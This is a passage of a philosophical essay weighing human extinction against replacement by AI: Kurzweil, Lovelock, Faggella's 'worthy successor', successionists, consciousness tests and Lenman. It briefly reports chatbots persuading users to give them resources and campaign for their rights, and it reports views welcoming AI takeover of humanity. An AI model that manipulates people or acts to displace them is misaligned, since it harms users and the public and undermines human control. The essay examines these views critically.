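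The same kind of multiplication can compare the two aims. Suppose the chance of survival is five-sixths, in line with Ord's estimate, and surviving civilisations achieve on average a fifth of what they could. One more percentage point of survival adds 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 to the expected value, while one more percentage point of quality adds 0.01 × 5/6, or about 0.008. On these numbers, a percentage point of quality is about four times as valuable, but it may be much harder to gain. People have fairly clear ideas about how to detect asteroids or contain a virus, but far less idea how to make a civilisation better for millions of years. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give extinction risks priority partly for this reason.

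The debate also depends on what "extinction" means. If only the survival of humans counts, most work on AI safety is an attempt to prevent extinction. But if a takeover by conscious machines also counts as survival, since intelligent life from Earth continues, most of that work is an attempt to improve the future. So two people could agree on exactly what to do and still vote differently on which aim matters more.

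In Common Dreams, Singer avoids choosing between distant aims by advising people to reduce extinction risk mainly in ways that also benefit those who are alive now or soon will be. If this is the decisive period, he thinks helping people escape poverty and get an education is about as likely as almost anything else to push history in the right direction. If it isn't, the help will still have been worthwhile. He recalls that Marx never imagined the terror that Lenin and Stalin would justify by appealing to the communist future. Aiming to benefit living people at least makes such excuses harder to use.

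The second half of Singer's reasoning is sound, but he gives no evidence that schooling reduces extinction risk as much as work aimed directly at the danger. A more educated world would have more people able to make vaccines, but also more able to make weapons. Some direct work, such as building better defences against pandemics, easily passes his test because it would save many lives this century even if no disease ever threatened the species. Research into what our successors should value passes only if they are likely to arrive while today's children are still alive.

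## Lovelock and Kurzweil on humans as a stage before machine intelligence

Bostrom and Ord want humans to choose carefully what comes after them. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil and the British scientist James Lovelock are more relaxed. They think humans have to produce intelligent machines and can then merge with them or give way to them. This prospect horrified the computer scientist Bill Joy, but Kurzweil and Lovelock are cheerful about it.

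### Joy's alarm and Dyson's reply

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, traces his fear to a 1998 conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Kurzweil told him that people would become robots or fuse with them. The philosopher John Searle, who was also there, objected that robots could not be conscious. Joy came to believe that his own work might help build the technology that replaced our species.

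Robots could drive us to extinction without hating us. Joy quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot-run industries to compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Moravec compared this to northern mammals displacing almost all the southern marsupials after a land bridge joined the Americas. Taxes might let people live well off the robots' work for a long time, but their survival would then depend on politics, because they would have no economic role. So when Joy says that the future doesn't need us, he means that it could go on without us, not that it would be just as good. He proposed relinquishment, which means giving up research that is too dangerous, as the United States had given up biological weapons.

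The physicist Freeman Dyson, who had debated Joy at Davos in 2001, replied in The New York Review of Books with *The Future Needs Us!* (2003). He agreed that the dangers were real but regarded relinquishment as censorship. He pointed out that biologists had halted gene-splicing experiments for ten months in the 1970s to work out safety rules, and that no serious health hazard had followed in 25 years. He also cited Milton's argument that a government should punish books only after they have done harm. The biologists' pause is a good precedent, though it was itself a short relinquishment. Milton's rule is a poor guide to extinction because nobody would be left to respond after the harm was done.

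Dyson defends the freedom to do research. Despite his title, he never argues that the future needs humans or says what it would need them for.

### Humans as midwives

In *Why the Future Might Actually Need Us* (2021), the theologian Marius Dorobantu calls the view he finds in Kurzweil and Lovelock the "midwife proposal". On this view, humans' role in the history of the universe is to bring machine intelligence into being, and after that the future no longer depends on them.

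Kurzweil expects humans to become part of the machine intelligence they create. He thinks technological progress will keep accelerating until the Singularity, a period of change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he divides history into six epochs. The first four are physics and chemistry, DNA, brains, and technology. In the fifth, human intelligence merges with technology. In the sixth, which he calls "The Universe Wakes Up", the merged beings spread outwards and rearrange matter into computers.

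Kurzweil says that the world will still be human after people merge with machines. Joy thought it far more likely that our humanity would be lost. Joy's friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. That is probably true, but people can get used to losing things that mattered. Kurzweil's account of what would stay human is thin. He says that ours is the species that inherently seeks to go beyond its limits, and Dorobantu objects that living things in general seem to do this. If this trait were all that remained of our humanity, almost any machine designed to exceed its limits would count as human.

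Lovelock did not expect humans to merge with machines. He was famous for the Gaia hypothesis, which says that living things and their surroundings form a single system that keeps the Earth fit for life. In *Novacene* (2019), he divided the history of this system into stages by how it used sunlight. Photosynthesis stored the Sun's energy, and steam engines, from 1712, used the energy stored in coal to do work. In the coming age, the Novacene, self-improving machines would turn sunlight into information. Lovelock called these machines cyborgs, although he meant beings made entirely of engineered materials, and he thought they would see us much as we see plants.

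Joy, Kurzweil and Lovelock made these forecasts:

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 2000 | Enough computing power for an intelligent robot by 2030 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045 |
| Lovelock | 2019 | Machines that think about 10,000 times as fast as people |

Kurzweil told Science Friday in 2024 that he was keeping his predicted date for the Singularity, but that human-level AI would probably arrive before 2029. Lovelock was vaguer about dates. The NZ Herald reported his prediction that cyborgs would rule the world by the end of this century, but in *James Lovelock*, a BBC Science Focus interview, he said their arrival was very difficult to predict.

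He based the figure of 10,000 on signals travelling about that much faster along copper wire than along nerves. At that rate, an hour's conversation with a human would seem to a machine to last nearly 14 months. But the speed of a thought depends on how many steps it takes as well as on how fast signals travel. Fast thinkers would also have to wait as long as anyone else for a tree to grow or an experiment to finish.

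### Why the machines might keep us

Lovelock thought a war between humans and machines unlikely, because each side would need the other. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The Sun is slowly getting hotter.
2. Living things keep the Earth cooler than it would otherwise be.
3. The machines will need a cool planet too, since neither they nor we can tolerate more than about 50 °C.
4. So the machines will keep living things, including humans.

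The second step has some support. On a hot day a conifer is cooler than a slate roof because it evaporates water. Marine algae take carbon from the air, and some of it sinks to the seabed when they die. Lovelock also helped to devise Daisyworld, a computer model of a planet where black daisies absorb heat and white ones reflect it. Black daisies thrive while the planet is cold and white ones spread as it warms, which keeps the temperature fairly steady without any intention. The model shows only that life could regulate a climate in this way. Meehan Crist's review *Our Cyborg Progeny*, in the London Review of Books, reports that Andrew Watson, who built Daisyworld with Lovelock, later suggested another explanation, that complex life could have evolved only on a planet whose climate had stayed stable, so we would find ourselves on one even if its stability were mostly luck.

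The limit of 50 °C makes more sense as a limit for the planet than for machines, because computer chips routinely run hotter than that. Lovelock believed that a surface temperature of 50 °C could set off a runaway greenhouse effect, which would endanger anyone living on Earth.

Dorobantu doubts that the Sun would be a high priority for the machines, since it will not overheat the Earth for several hundred million years. Lovelock's own estimate that they would think 10,000 times as fast as we do strengthens the objection, because 300 million years would seem to them like three trillion. But Lovelock also considered nearer dangers. He thought that a cool planet would better withstand a shock such as a huge volcanic eruption, and that the machines would want to limit the present warming. However, humans are causing that warming, which could give the machines a reason to want fewer of us.

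The machines might also find a better way to keep cool. Lovelock expected them to be capable of large engineering projects, such as covering parts of the Earth with mirrors. Dorobantu asks why machines that decided to keep forests and algae would also keep humans, who have done more than any other species to upset the Earth's temperature. Lovelock told BBC Science Focus that humans contribute more through their intelligence than through their metabolism. This is a weak defence, because the machines would have plenty of intelligence themselves. Crist wonders whether they would keep us out of nostalgia or a sense of humour.

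Lovelock did not claim that the arrangement would last. In Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), a text adapted from the book, he says that the machines will need us "initially at least". Dorobantu presents a "peaceful retirement" for humans as part of Lovelock's forecast, but in Nautilus Lovelock only asks how we might arrange one. Powell's *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* (2019) quotes him as expecting that, in the longer term, "organic Gaia will probably die". Machines that needed no oxygen might replace green plants with solar-powered plants that bear batteries instead of fruit. Since Lovelock thought that the Novacene could last about a billion years, the cooling argument supports human survival only for the beginning of it.

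### Whether the universe has a goal

Kurzweil and Lovelock are calm about humans being a stage before machine intelligence, partly because they think the universe may have a goal that machines can serve better than we can. Kurzweil says the universe's "ultimate destiny" is to fill with intelligence. In the 2003 interview *The technology of universal intelligence*, he says he supposes that one could call this an end in itself. Lovelock is more tentative. He writes that there may be a small chance that the cyborgs will evolve to complete the purpose of the universe, "whatever that may be", and that perhaps this purpose is to turn the cosmos into information.

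Dorobantu replies that if the universe favoured intelligence, there should be plenty of it by now. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, and a machine civilisation that started a few hundred million years before us could have spread across the galaxy. Yet astronomers see no sign of one (the Fermi paradox). Kurzweil and Lovelock both answer that we are the first. Lovelock argued that no one else had had time to evolve, since evolution took 3.7 billion years to produce us. But some planets are billions of years older than the Earth, so time alone cannot be the reason. He also said that intelligent life required an extremely improbable chain of events. That would explain why we see no other civilisations, but it also makes it hard to believe that the universe favours intelligence.

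Kurzweil admits that we are very unlikely to be first, and replies that somebody has to be. A better answer would be that if machine civilisations quickly occupy every star they reach, new species can evolve only where these civilisations have not yet arrived, so a young species would usually see no sign of others. This would explain the silence even if intelligence is fairly common, but it would do so equally well in a universe with no goal.

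Dorobantu also objects that, by the second law of thermodynamics, the universe as a whole moves from order to disorder. The law still allows order to grow in one place at the expense of another, as it has on Earth, so intelligence could spread for a very long time, though not forever. He adds that nobody can convert matter into information, because information is a way of describing matter and not another kind of stuff. This is a fair objection to Lovelock's wording, but it applies less to Kurzweil, who talks of reorganising matter so that it can compute.

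Even if the universe did tend towards intelligence, that would not make the tendency good. The universe also tends towards disorder, and that does not oblige anyone to create more of it. Joy made a similar point about "gray goo", imaginary swarms of self-copying machines that consume all life on Earth. He wrote that they might be superior in an evolutionary sense without being valuable.

The proposal also assumes that the machines will be conscious, which Searle denied in the hotel bar. If they are not conscious, they cannot wake the universe, however clever they are. Dorobantu wrote that AI had made great progress in outward performance but none towards consciousness. He could not really know the second part, since there is no agreed test for consciousness. The lack of a test should also trouble anyone who expects machines to wake the universe.

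He worries that if spreading intelligence were the ultimate goal, people would matter only as far as they helped to spread it, and refusing to merge with a machine would be morally wrong. He accepts that neither Kurzweil nor Lovelock intends this. The problem goes away if intelligence is one good among several, but then the universe's supposed goal is no longer enough to decide whether humans should give way to machines.

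### The objections that need God

None of these objections depends on religion, but others in Dorobantu's paper do. He admits, though, that Christian thinkers have said things that sound like Kurzweil. The Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin called humankind "evolution becoming conscious of itself", and the Catholic theologian Karl Rahner thought that matter tends to evolve towards spirit.

Dorobantu follows the Orthodox theologian Dumitru Stăniloae, who holds that the world exists so that humans can meet God in it, and that they cannot make it such a meeting place without God's help. Christians also believe that humans bear God's image and that God became human in Jesus. Dorobantu infers that humans, despite their limits, are in a way enough, and that the universe has already woken up in beings who can respond to God and needs no further stage.

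If these premises are true, the need for humans is constitutive and permanent, which is the geocentric position. Someone who rejects the premises has no reason to accept that conclusion. Even someone who accepts them might hesitate, because a successor to humans could still have value even if humans are enough and the universe doesn't need one.

Dorobantu also asks what a universe full of intelligence would be for. An atheist can ask this too, and it is hard to imagine what anyone would do once every atom was computing. Dorobantu suggests that only an infinite God could keep giving the beings in such a universe a purpose, but that answer works only if God exists. Kurzweil could also reply that every account of purpose has to stop somewhere. His stops at intelligence and Stăniloae's at the meeting with God, and neither man can say what his final purpose is for.

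### Needed at the start but not afterwards

Lovelock's view is centrist about what humans must do. He thought electronic life could not arise by itself on a lifeless planet, and that there is no other intelligence in the universe. So the survival of intelligence depends on humans until machines can manage alone. His view is nihilist about whether humans must remain after that, because in *Novacene* he cares that the intelligence of Earth survives, whoever has it.

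Suppose the machines become self-sufficient in 2100. If an asteroid killed every human in 2099, the universe would lose perhaps a billion years of understanding. If it hit in 2101 and the machines survived, it would still be terrible for the people it killed, but the long-run future would be no worse. The replacement ratio would have risen from about 0 to about 1 in two years.

Unlike Bostrom, Ord and Faggella, who want people to influence what their successors are like, Lovelock leaves the cyborgs to design themselves. Humans help bring them into existence but have almost no say in what they become. This would be reasonable if any very intelligent machine were bound to be a good successor, but he gives little reason to think so.

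Kurzweil is harder to place because his position depends on whether the merged beings count as human. If they are human in the broad sense, humans never disappear, and he does not have to say whether the future could do without them. If Joy is right that nothing human would survive the merger, Kurzweil's future differs from Lovelock's mainly in how humans disappear.

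## The proposal to build AI that is worthy of replacing humanity

Daniel Faggella, an American AI market researcher, wants people to decide first what a machine would have to be like to deserve to replace humanity, whereas Lovelock was content to let the machines design themselves. Faggella calls an AI that meets this standard a "worthy successor", one so capable and morally valuable that we would want it to replace us. Other people who welcome replacement set a much lower standard, and some require only greater intelligence.

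### The flame and the torch

Faggella gave his reasons in a talk that Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes. They run roughly as follows:

1. Consciousness makes experience and moral value possible, and nothing else that exists may be as rare or as precious.
2. Humanity is like a torch that carries this flame at present, but it may not be the best carrier.
3. AI might spread the flame much further, and have joys and kinds of value that humans cannot imagine.
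4. If so, we should let it, even if humans do not last.

A worthy successor must therefore be conscious and able to go on creating value after we are gone. These requirements rule out a brilliant machine that feels nothing, as well as a blissful mind that soon breaks down.

Intelligence does not guarantee the second trait. *A case against successionism for galaxy brain Gavin* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which someone replaces all ants with "Ants 2.0", which are as clever as pigeons but have no instinct to dig nests, leave scent trails or look after their young. They soon die out, leaving no ants of either kind. Machines could fail in the same way if civilisation depends on a human trait that nobody thought to copy. But people could test for this failure in advance by leaving a colony of machines to run itself for a few decades.

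Faggella thinks it would be silly to try to preserve the human species as it is, because that would "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes". Vox's reporter finds his conclusion repugnant but agrees that "human" has never been a fixed category, since farming changed the shape of our jaws long before gene editing. But the fact that humans will change is not a reason for something else to replace them. Kulveit (2025) makes a similar objection in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. He says successionists often defend the modest claim that some handover might one day be desirable, then treat it as support for the handover that is likely to happen if nobody intervenes.

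Faggella is less open to this complaint than most, because he does not welcome just any successor. Part of his interview with Robert Wright (2026), *AI After Us*, was about succession scenarios to avoid. He mostly wants people now to work out what should follow them. In *Brian Thomas Swimme*, an episode of his podcast The Trajectory named after its guest, he says that the series is about how to define and create a worthy successor. The podcast has published at least 30 interviews on the subject and points listeners to his essay on a "Goldilocks Zone" for governing advanced AI. In TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, he also says that there should be the right amount of AI regulation. This doesn't make clear how much he wants, but it does separate him from people who want none.

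His own argument supports great patience, for the same reason that Bostrom put safety ahead of speed. If the flame could burn for a billion years, even a slightly better chance of a conscious successor would be worth a very long delay, unless the delay made some other disaster much more likely.

### The symposium in New York

Faggella gave the talk at an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape American AI policy. Vox concludes that successionism is not a fringe view. The guest list is weak evidence for this, since people go to meetings out of curiosity or to argue. Faggella himself told one dissenting speaker that he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

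Those who did agree wanted different things. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist proposed asking AI how best to merge it with humans, then letting it control its own evolution and ours. He expected only a select group of people to survive the change. A researcher from a large AI company said he did not mind if no humans survived, because AI had learned from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. By that standard, a library would also keep the human spirit alive, and a machine that knew every love poem ever written might still not love anything.

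The dissenting speaker, former member of Congress Brad Carson, said that AI could be just a tool for human flourishing. A good tool preferably feels nothing, so that its owners can copy it or switch it off without wronging it, whereas Faggella's worthy successor has to feel. People who followed Carson would therefore try not to build conscious AI, and what they built would be unfit to succeed us however intelligent it became. If AI became conscious anyway, treating it as a tool would be hard to defend, but people could stop doing so without giving it control of the world.

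### Whether something better has to replace us

In a line Kulveit quotes, Faggella imagines a being that is "above man as man is above rodents". The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks in *Superhuman Moral Standing* whether any being could deserve priority over us as a human does over a frog. The simplest way to deserve it would be to have much more of something that already counts morally. If what counts is the capacity for pleasure and suffering, and a machine has 1,000 times as much as a person, a strict utilitarian might save the machine before 999 people.

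However, saving one being before another in an emergency doesn't justify replacing the other. Most people would save a child before a frog, but few think the world would be better without frogs. To justify replacement, Faggella also needs the premise that humans would be in the way.

On a cosmic scale, humans and a successor would hardly compete for resources. The Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and the Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ of them, or one part in 2.2 billion. A successor that could use the rest of the Sun's light, and then other stars, would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth to us. The research organisation Forethought suggests a similar deal, in which present values govern the surrounding region of space and distant places are used to produce as much value as possible. This resembles Baum and Owe's division between the Earth and the cosmos. Competition would be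 more serious early on, while the machines still needed land and electricity on Earth, and humans might be unable to enforce the deal. But we should doubt that a successor is worthy of replacing us if it would not give up one part in two billion of the Sun's light for the beings that made it.

According to Vox, successionists think it is wrong to align AI with human values, because AI could become our moral superior. But we would have to use our own values to judge whether an AI was worthy of replacing us. If those values are good enough for that, it is hard to see why we should not try to give them to AI, and if they are not, we have no way to tell a morally superior AI from a monstrous one. A successionist can reply that people often recognise abilities greater than their own, as a weak chess player does when she loses to a grandmaster. But chess players agree on what counts as winning,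 while humans and AI may not agree on what counts as morally better.

Forethought gives two replies to the worry that such a future would seem alien to us. Human values will also shift dramatically over long periods, so a future in human hands might seem alien too. And on many philosophical views, the objective good is what we would want after ideal reflection. Both replies apply only if the AI actually pursues the good rather than merely talking well about it.

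### Four relatives of the proposal

The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose forecast of robot-run industries alarmed Joy, accepted the replacement of humanity long before Faggella did. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected machines to inherit human culture and carry it on without our genes. Kulveit quotes him as saying that this does not alarm him much because he thinks of such machines as our progeny, "ourselves in more potent form".

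Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2025, also compares AIs to children. In an article that Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* summarises, he asks whether parents would want a button that turned a child off if it did the wrong thing. They would not, but they also don't give their children the power of an army. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton said that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". But people who object to being killed usually do so because they want to go on living, whether or not they think their DNA is sacred.

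Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at Warwick in the 1990s, welcomed a future without humans, without presenting it as a continuation of the human family. He described capitalism as something like an artificial intelligence assembling itself from human materials. In a 1994 essay he wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". He later argued that a truly advanced mind would have only one goal, which is to increase its own intelligence.

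Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posts as Beff Jezos and calls it a "meta-religion" based on faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. He argues from physics that the universe favours futures in which matter has become better at capturing free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and turning it into entropy, and he wants to speed this process up. According to a website promoting the movement, quoted in *Should The Future Be Human?*, its supporters have no affinity for biological humans "or even the human mind structure". A forest fire also turns free energy into entropy, and very quickly, so we need more than this principle to decide which processes are worth speeding up.

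Larry Page's views are less certain, because his "specieist" remark became public through other people. Business Insider reported that he made it at Elon Musk's 44th birthday celebration, and that Musk replied that yes, he was pro-human. In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes hearing the two men argue along these lines at a party. Page seems to have thought that digital minds should be free to take over, but an argument at a party is weak evidence of what he would require of them.

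| View | What should continue | Must the successor be conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| Faggella | Experience, and the creation of new value | Yes |
| Moravec | Human culture in stronger bodies | Likeness to us matters more |
| Land | Intelligence that increases itself | No |
| Effective accelerationism | Growth in intelligence and in the use of energy | No, though its texts mention consciousness |
| Page, as others report him | Digital life | Unclear |

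These thinkers would respond differently to an unconscious machine that killed everyone and turned the galaxy into paperclips. Faggella would say that the flame had gone out, and that this was about the worst thing that could happen short of mass suffering. Moravec could hardly see himself in such a child. Land would deny that anything so intelligent would stay interested in paperclips. Verdon's physical principle, taken literally, would make the machine a great success, since it would capture more free energy than any civilisation so far.

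Most people who like e/acc probably don't take the principle literally. Vox counts the investor Marc Andreessen among e/acc's prominent supporters because he listed e/acc thinkers among the "patron saints" in his manifesto. But he also wrote there that we will always be the masters of technology, "not mastered by technology", which is closer to Carson's view than to Verdon's. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Verdon "you cannot outaccelerate me", but he was boasting about speed, not taking a position on who should inherit the Earth.

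Faggella is a centrist. He gives humans a task that only they can do, handing over to a worthy successor, and he thinks everything afterward depends on how well they do it. He is a nihilist only in his view that humans need not be there permanently. He does not think value is an illusion, and he would put the replacement ratio for an unworthy successor near 0. Moravec is also a centrist, though he was more relaxed about the handover. Land is much nearer to the nihilist position, because what he cared about was never human.

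### Alexander's conditions

The American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote *Should The Future Be Human?*, first thought that an unbridgeable gap in values separated Page and e/acc from people like Musk. Then he realized that he would side with Page if robots and cyborgs settled the galaxy, argued about politics, made art we could not understand and remembered us fondly, but with Musk if a paperclip-making AI destroyed all records of us for their atoms. He expects something in between and lists what would make him more willing to accept it.

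He thinks it might be a total loss if consciousness disappeared from the universe. He would also prefer a society of separate individuals to a single mind spread over many machines. Some AI models already have millions of running copies, but he is not sure whether a crowd of them would be more like a nation or a hive. He also wants art, philosophy and curiosity to survive. Any machine with a goal will study physics because physics is useful, but music may be a by-product of how human brains work, and an AI optimised solely for one goal might have no use for it.

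Alexander does not expect humans to avoid the problem by merging with AI. He points out that surgeons could implant swords in people's arms, but nobody wants them to. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander also says that humans have never merged with their tools, but this is an overstatement, since many people have pacemakers and cochlear implants. Still, these devices restore lost bodily functions and leave the mind much as it was, whereas keeping up with a far more intelligent machine might mean rewriting nearly all of the brain.

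Even if an AI met all these conditions, Alexander would object to replacement by force. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill us and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes of their own, but he bets that even Page would side with the humans. He says that the aliens would violate basic rights to life, liberty and property, and that if they want to kill us they are not as superior as they think. Williams, who imagined similar visitors, appealed instead to loyalty.

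This rules out massacre but not every way humans could disappear. In Alexander's own happy story, humans may die out because they come to prefer robot lovers to one another. No one's rights are violated, yet many people would still think something had gone badly wrong, particularly if a company had designed the robots to be hard to leave.

### Checking before the handover

The condition that matters most to both Faggella and Alexander, that the successor can feel, is also the hardest to check, and there may be nobody left to find out if it feels nothing.

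Asking an AI whether it is conscious won't settle the question. A system trained on billions of sentences in which people describe their feelings can produce more such sentences whether or not it has feelings. Its denials are no better evidence because, as Kulveit notes, companies often instruct their models to deny being conscious. Without such instructions, chatbots face pressure to claim consciousness, since those that do are more likely to win people's protection.

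Researchers have therefore tried to find signs of consciousness in the internal workings of AI systems. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed 14 features that leading theories connect with consciousness, such as a "global workspace" that makes information available to all the specialised parts of a mind. They judged that no AI of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical obstacle to building one with these features. In 2025 Anthropic researchers planted concepts in language models' internal activity and asked the models whether they noticed anything. The best model named the planted concept about a fifth of the time. This suggests that it has some access to its own states, but doesn't show that it feels anything, since a thermostat with a fault light also reports on its own state.

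A checklist can be no better than the theories it comes from, and those theories disagree. In a large experiment, also published in 2025, rival teams tested two of the leading theories on 256 people, and the results went against important predictions of both. Scientists have not settled which theory is right even for humans, whose consciousness nobody doubts.

Some researchers think this approach is mistaken because computation isn't enough for consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks real artificial consciousness is unlikely on the present path, but more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. On one version of this idea, a conscious system must be autopoietic, meaning it continually produces and maintains its own parts, as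 a cell does. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, Schwitzgebel replies that he doesn't see why consciousness should require this, and that engineers could design a standard AI system to do it anyway. Faggella's two traits might go together if Seth is right, because a machine that could keep itself going for ages would be more like an organism. But if Schwitzgebel is right, we could build a machine that maintains itself perfectly and still not know whether it is conscious.

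A test for consciousness may tell us little if unconscious machines can pass it too. Suppose that before testing we think a machine has a 30 per cent chance of being conscious, and that a conscious machine would pass 95 per cent of the time. How much a pass should reassure us that the machine is conscious still depends on how often unconscious machines pass.

| Unconscious machines that pass | Chance that a machine which passes is conscious |
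|---|---|
| 5% | 89% |
| 30% | 58% |
| 60% | 40% |
| 95% | 30% |

In the last row the test is useless. Nobody knows which row we are in, because to find out we would have to try the test on machines already known to be unconscious, and whether they are unconscious is what is in dispute. Repeating the test does not help if the same flaw produces the same error each time. Even in the top row, a handover would carry an 11 per cent risk of ending all experience.

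The other conditions are easier to check but may not last. A successor that redesigns itself could be conscious and musical on the day of the handover and lose both traits later, if they slowed it down. Suppose the chance of losing consciousness for good is one in 1,000 per century. The chance that it survives *n* centuries is then

*P* = 0.999ⁿ

This is 99 per cent after 1,000 years, 37 per cent after 100,000 years and about 0.005 per cent after a million. Faggella is thinking of even longer periods, so a successor would need an almost perfect way of protecting its own worth. Machines would have to want to do this, but they might manage it better than we do, since they could check each new version against the old one.

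This doesn't prove that machines can't be conscious, but it is a reason not to make the handover irreversible. If humans and machines lived side by side, a mistake about machine consciousness would waste resources but would not end consciousness. Some philosophers have suggested building conscious machines only as insurance, to carry on if a catastrophe killed us. Successors whose consciousness we couldn't verify would be much easier to accept in that case, because otherwise no one would be left.

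Alexander reaches a similar practical conclusion. He thinks that making a successor we could be proud of takes the same work as making one we could trust with decisions about humanity's fate, and that such an AI will not appear by default.

### Why the idea spreads and how many people accept it

In the main part of his 2025 essay, Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, asks why successionism might spread, whether or not it is true. His answer begins with the people who build advanced AI. Most of them know the arguments that it could be disastrous, and they also want to think of themselves as good. They may also grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete and fear being on the wrong side of history. A story in which replacing humanity is a noble step in cosmic evolution relieves all of this discomfort by making the builder a hero. Kulveit expects people to assemble such stories from already popular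 ideas, like the fight against prejudice, guilt about the environment and the belief that progress is good.

This is plausible and testable. If he is right, successionism should be more common among people who work on the most advanced systems than among equally well-informed people who don't. So far the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Moravec was writing in the 1980s and Land in the early 1990s, when hardly anyone felt guilty about building dangerous AI, so the discomfort cannot explain where the idea came from, though it could explain why it is popular now.

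Explaining why a belief spreads does not refute it. People might find it comforting to believe that their plane will land safely, and it nearly always does. A commenter on the essay objected that one could write almost the same piece about AI safety, whose supporters can also see themselves as heroes, and that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering them. Kulveit's explanation does not affect the arguments for successionism. But if AI researchers would be drawn to the view whether or not it was true, the fact that some clever ones hold it is only weak evidence for it.

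He answers some of those arguments in an appendix. He says humans could become much wiser, individually and collectively, so we should improve ourselves before deciding whether to hand over to AI. He adds that we understand consciousness and value so poorly that we might destroy something important without knowing it was there. These are good reasons to delay handing over, but not to rule it out forever. His claim that extinction would betray our ancestors, who suffered to get us here, is less convincing, because many of them would have been just as dismayed by our religion or customs.

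Kulveit also says that most people want their children to inherit the future, so replacement would probably require force or trickery. Surveys give only indirect support for this. Faggella's company, Emerj, asked 32 AI researchers about the place of humans after advanced AI arrives, but even a perfectly random sample of that size could be off by about 17 percentage points either way. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad. That forecast doesn't show whether the researchers would accept such an outcome.

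In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. Only 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation. People who insist on keeping control of AI are unlikely to want it to replace them, though the poll had no question about a successor that had passed Faggella's test.

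Majority approval would be an odd way to decide whether an AI is worthy of replacing humanity, because an AI that was good at persuasion could win the vote without being conscious. Kulveit observes that chatbots have already persuaded some users to give them resources and campaign for their rights.

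## Lenman's argument that the date of human extinction does not matter

The philosopher James Lenman doubts that it matters a great deal when humans give way to something else, though supporters and critics of a worthy successor agree that it does. In "On Becoming Extinct" (2002), he argues that humanity will end sooner or later, and that from the impersonal standpoint it is hard to say why later would be better. His argument applies even if nothing comes after us.

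### An end that has to come

Lenman's argument has five parts:

1. Humanity will end at some time, so people can change only the date.
2. Whenever it ends, some generation will be the last and will see its hopes cut short.
3. From the impersonal standpoint, it doesn't matter which generation this is.
4. History has no goal or natural length, so an early end would not leave it incomplete.
5. Extra good lives do not in themselves make the world better.

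The universe will support life for only a limited time, and Handfield, in *A good exit*, knows of no theory of its fate on which our species could last forever. Everyone dies too, but it still matters whether a woman dies at 20 or at 90. The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, discusses a young person killed by a bus after stepping off the kerb. To judge what she lost, we imagine that there was no accident, not that the bus only injured her and she died a few weeks later. Mogensen thinks we should judge extinction in the same way, by imagining its cause away as completely as we can.

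Lenman would reply that humanity, unlike a person, has no normal lifespan, so extinction cannot cut it short in the way that death at 20 cuts short a person's life. In a passage that Handfield quotes, he says that today will seem to have been the childhood of our species if humans last for countless millennia, and its old age if they disappear tomorrow.

Handfield agrees. He imagines one human population the size of New York's that lasts a fairly short time and another the size of Swindon's that lasts much longer. Both contain the same number of equally good lives. He sees no reason to prefer either, which suggests that length has no value of its own. But a longer human history would normally contain more people, and his example doesn't show whether that would make it better.

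### Unfinished business

A person can reject any grand plan for history and still think that humans have unfinished projects. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote in 1978 that it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because some of its long-term endeavours are not yet complete. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) develops this idea. Relativity and quantum mechanics are only about 100 years old, so science may have barely begun. Knutzen thinks that the reason for humans to continue has to come from goods such as knowledge. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason to keep the species going. Making sure that nobody goes hungry may be more urgent than exploring space, but it is not such a reason, since nobody would be hungry if there were no people.

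Handfield points out that reasons of this kind eventually stop applying. If what matters is the highest point that humans reach, a longer history helps only while they are still progressing towards it. A long decline might even spoil the record, as some boxing fans think Muhammad Ali's last two fights spoiled his. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, objects that any such extra value will conflict with the welfare of future people. If finishing physics took 10,000 miserable generations, few people would want it finished. Unfinished business is therefore a centrist reason for humanity to survive, because it no longer applies once humans have done the work or passed it on.

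Preserving what humans have already made is an even weaker reason. Handfield supposes that a meteorite will kill everyone, but the contents of the Uffizi Gallery in Florence will survive some years longer if one person first suffers something like a hard kick in the shins. He doesn't think saving the paintings would justify that suffering, because nobody would be left to see them.

### What the last generation loses

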